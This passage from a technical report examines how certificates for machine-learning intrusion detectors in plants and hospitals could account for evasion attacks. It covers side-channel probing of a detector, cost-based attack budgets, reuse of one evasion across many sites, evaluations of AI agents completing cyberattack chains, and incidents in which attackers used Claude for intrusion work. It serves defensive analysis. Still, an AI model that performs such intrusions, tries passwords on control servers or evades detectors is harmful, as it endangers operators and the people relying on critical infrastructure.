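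Ennaji and colleagues tried to evade a random forest detector without querying it. They sent slightly varied, harmless-looking traffic past the detector and monitored its response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. They used changes in these measurements to infer which features mattered most to the detector, then altered those features. Recall fell from 97% to 44%.

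The fall in recall is large, but the attacker in this experiment has unusual access. Someone who can read a detector's processor load and memory use probably already controls the machine it runs on or the software that manages it, and might find it easier to switch the detector off. Outsiders also could not time a detector that receives only a copy of the traffic, as is common in plants and hospitals, because it does not delay the original packets. The researchers also raised the number of packets, the duration and the packets per second separately, which usually produces flows that cannot exist.

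One test of whether anyone would notice the probing used an isolation forest trained to separate normal from manipulated traffic. The forest caught only 16% of the manipulated traffic. But its AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, so the low detection rate may be due more to the isolation forest than to the probing being hard to detect. Plant networks have few machines and regular traffic, so a simple rule that reports any machine with a new pattern of connections might do better.

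Operators can limit an attacker's queries in several ways. One defence that Ennaji and colleagues review looks for repeated, similar traffic as a sign of probing. Operators can also send alerts over a separate network, so that an intruder on the plant's network cannot read them. Automatic blocking undermines that secrecy, because each blocked connection shows the attacker that the detector flagged it. None of these measures helps if the attacker has a copy of the model and needs to access the live network only once.

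### Access, computing time and damage to the attack

Studies of process detectors count the sensors an attacker alters, but they assume the attacker already controls those sensors and don't measure the effort of gaining that control. Gaining it could take anything from one stolen password to a visit to each cabinet on the site. Operators have more influence over access than over any other part of the attacker's effort, because they decide which links carry authenticated signals and which machines can reach the controllers.

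Computing time hardly limits attackers. The black-box attack on WADI easily kept up with the running testbed. Kireev and colleagues tried a more thorough search, keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of only the best one, and the success rate changed by less than one percentage point. An operator can't slow down an attacker's computer, so assuming a limit on computing adds nothing to a certificate.

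Evasion may also make an attack less useful to the attacker. Padding that doubles the size of every message halves the rate at which an intruder can copy a hospital's records over the same connection. A flood of requests slowed to a twentieth of its original rate to pass as normal traffic may no longer overwhelm its target. Only six of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed considered whether the altered input keeps its original meaning. Kireev and colleagues deliberately do not require this, because they consider any feasible change that achieves the attacker's goal within budget a valid threat. That is sensible for fraud, where the goal is money. For a plant, a certifier would have to define the goal, for example as a tank level above a stated height, and count an evasion only if the altered attack still achieves it.

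### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues propose measuring changes by what they cost the attacker. They give the example of a fraud detector that sees the amount of a payment and the type of device that sent it. It makes little sense to ask whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is "small", but the change has a price. Their attacker starts with an input x, can afford changes up to a budget ε, and looks for an altered input x′ that the model misclassifies and that satisfies

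c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here c is the total effort the changes take. The effort per change may differ between features, and between raising and lowering a value.

A certified radius can measure the effort of evasion quite differently from such a budget. Suppose a plant's detector examines outgoing connections using two features, the age of the destination's domain name in years and the amount of data sent in megabytes, and a robustness certificate covers any change of length up to 0.5. An attacker who wants a domain name that is 0.4 years older has to buy one, at an assumed price of $1,000 per year of age. Sending more data costs one cent per megabyte.

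| Change | Length of change | Cost | Covered by the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name 0.4 years older | 0.4 | $400 | Yes |
| 3 extra megabytes | 3 | 3 cents | No |

The certificate rules out a $400 evasion but not a 3-cent one. An attacker with $20 could make the domain name only about a week older but could add as much as 2,000 megabytes. A certificate against that attacker would have to extend 0.02 units in the domain-age direction and 2,000 in the megabytes direction.

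Randomized smoothing can stretch the noise in this way, but noise on that scale would hide almost all the information the detector could get from the amount of data. To withstand changes that take little effort, a detector must either make little use of the features they affect or be monotone in them, so that extra data never makes a connection look safer. Rescaling the features would alter the lengths in the example, but a radius would match the effort available to the attacker only if the scale reflected how much effort each change takes.

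Kireev and colleagues also account for the attacker's gain g from a successful attack. They define the attacker's utility as g minus the cost c, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some margin τ. If altering the input does not affect the gain, this is equivalent to a cost budget of g − τ, which varies by target. They found that defences that treat all inputs as equally important can make a model less robust to attackers who value some inputs more than others.

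Under this approach, the operator can also reduce the attacker's expected gain. A hospital that can restore its systems from backups within a day has less reason to pay a ransom, so fewer evasions are worth their cost. The calculation can also include the risk of discovery as an expected loss.

Setting the prices is the weak point. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a defence that holds at those prices also holds against anyone who has to pay more. For Twitter bots, they assumed that attackers could buy accounts and interactions on darknet markets. The price of altering one pressure reading in a chemical works is much harder to find, and nobody can put a dollar value on the gain from sabotage carried out for a government.

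An attack also gives only an upper bound on the cost of evasion. If one search finds an evasion that costs $400, another may find one for $5. The search that Kireev and colleagues use tries only selected values of each feature and follows one path, so it can miss cheaper evasions. They also treated the features an attacker can change as independent of one another, which is seldom true of network traffic. Certifying that evasion costs at least $400 requires a proof that no cheaper change works.

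### One discovery, many sites

Even an accurate cost may apply only to the first attacker. Suppose that finding an evasion costs D, that each later attempt costs E, and that the attacker tries it at n sites and succeeds at a share t of them. The average cost per success is

(D + nE) / (nt)

With D = $60,000 and E = $100, one success at one site costs $60,100. If the attacker tries the same evasion at 50 sites and it works at half of them, each success costs $2,600. A small waterworks that nobody would spend $60,000 to attack could still be a worthwhile target as one of 50.

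The result depends heavily on t, which few studies measure. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 15 of the 53 studies tested whether an attack on one model also worked on another. In the FEVA-ICS tests, attacks prepared on a substitute model harmed a random forest much less than attacks that queried it. Local training may therefore lower t, and vendors may lower it by giving customers different versions of a model.

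Attacks also take less effort to reuse when their code is public. Code was public for only 21 of the 61 attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues catalogued, so anyone who wanted to use the rest had to rebuild them from the description. Rebuilding an attack used to take considerable skill, but AI systems that write and run programs are likely to make it easier.

### Skill supplied by AI systems

Two studies from RAND, a research organisation, show how quickly an assumption about skill can go out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial gave 157 people security challenges that included three complete attack chains, and half of them could use AI models from 2025. Access to AI made no statistically significant difference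 to most results, and almost nobody completed the harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with a technical background.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human operator did little except deal with stalled processes. The trial's participants had had eight hours and the help of a chatbot. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. But anyone who had relied on the trial to certify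 that novices could not complete these attacks would have been wrong within months.

One agent also saved time and money by reusing a different model's progress on the same target, and no human had to pass on the discovery.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI warns that its longest estimates rest on only six tasks.

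AISI also runs simulated attacks on small networks it calls cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" models an industrial control system, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
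| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

The improvement in Mythos Preview came from a later version of the same model, so a certifier who watched only for the release of new models would have missed it. With only ten attempts, though, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The failure on Cooling Tower in April is also weak evidence about the model's industrial skills, because the model got stuck in the parts of the simulation that use ordinary IT, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

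Completing an intrusion is not evidence of evading a learned detector. AISI gave the models network access at the start, and its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. The RAND challenges had no active defenders either. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time response to its ranges. An industrial range with a learned detector set to a realistic false-positive rate would provide much better evidence for certification. Evaluators could run each attack twice, once ignoring the detector's alerts and once ending the attempt at the first alert, and compare the results to measure how much the detector slowed the agent down.

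### Intrusions outside the laboratory

The best-documented case of AI assistance near an industrial system is an intrusion into a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how an unknown attacker broke into the utility's business network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. Claude found a server that connected the business network with the control systems, identified it as valuable and tried many passwords on it. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

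The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied the missing knowledge within hours. Dragos adds that the techniques were well known and that current models do not give attackers new industrial capabilities. The case suggests that AI reduced the skill an attacker needs much more than it reduced the difficulty of gaining access, since a password still stopped the attack. Dragos does not describe a learned detector, so the case is not evidence that one was evaded.

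Attackers have reportedly used Claude against industrial and health organisations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including chemical manufacturers, and succeeded in a few cases. HIPAA Journal, citing Anthropic's findings, describes another campaign against targets including healthcare providers and emergency services, in which the attacker let Claude choose which data to steal.

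The case most relevant to defended networks is a ransomware attack on a company. According to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, AI agents got through several layers of the company's security and did work that would normally take human teams around two weeks. Some of that account comes from the attacker's claims during the ransom negotiations. Getting through those layers does not establish that the agents evaded a learned model, because an intruder can also use a stolen password or switch software off.

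Most attackers seem to use AI for familiar techniques. Paubox, an email security company, cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted activity involved techniques with at most one known precedent. This fits the argument that real intruders have easier options than evading a model, at least while those options still work. Avery trained a language model to disguise programs from a commercial security product, which is more direct evidence that AI can supply skill in evasion.

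### The assumptions a certificate would have to state

A certificate against evasion would need to state at least seven assumptions. The evidence supports some better than others, and an operator can enforce only some of them.

| Assumption | How well the evidence supports it | Whether an operator can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Which sensors, links and features an attacker can alter | Well: results on process detectors change greatly with access | Largely, though many old devices cannot authenticate their signals |
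| Which changes are permitted | Fairly well where physics or a protocol sets limits; otherwise mostly a guess | Partly: a network can reject impossible messages but not ordinary padding |
| What the attacker knows | Full knowledge is a safe assumption for a model sold to many customers; secrecy is a guess | Partly, if the site trains its own model and protects its records |
| How many queries the attacker can make | Attacks often need hundreds or thousands, but the number a live plant would tolerate is a guess | Yes on the live network, no on a copy |
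| How much time and skill the attacker has | Poorly: the RAND results changed within months | No |
| What effect the attack must still have | Well where instruments can measure physical harm, poorly for theft or delay | Largely, with physical safeguards and backups |
| When the certificate expires | Strong evidence that it must expire, little on when | Yes |

A limit of 100 queries does not constrain an attacker who can buy the model and query it privately, so a certificate for a widely sold product should assume unlimited private queries. For a model that one site trains on protected data, a limit on live queries is reasonable if the site has tested whether its staff notice probing. As a simple test, a team can send harmless variations of real traffic for a week and record when someone asks about them.

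Assumptions about how much time and skill an attack takes are the least reliable. A scheme that scores attack potential gives points for both, and those points could be out of date before the certificate expires. It would be safer to assume an expert attacker and give credit only for obstacles that the operator maintains, such as authenticated sensors or a separate network for alerts. Evaluators could still report how long their attack took if they also gave the date, the AI tools they used and what they spent on them.

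AISI's estimates are only a rough guide to the expiry date. The length of tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, and almost threefold if it doubles every eight months. Neither figure measures how hard it is to evade a detector, and AISI doesn't offer its trend as a forecast.

Restricting access to the strongest models gives some protection, but perhaps not for long. In AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on security tasks, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. It does not know whether downloadable models will match the most recent advances as quickly. A one-year certificate could therefore still be in force after the skill it assumes attackers lack has become widely available. A six-month term would be more cautious, though still a guess, and the certificate should end sooner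 if the owner retrains the detector, changes its alarm threshold or learns of an attack that evades it.
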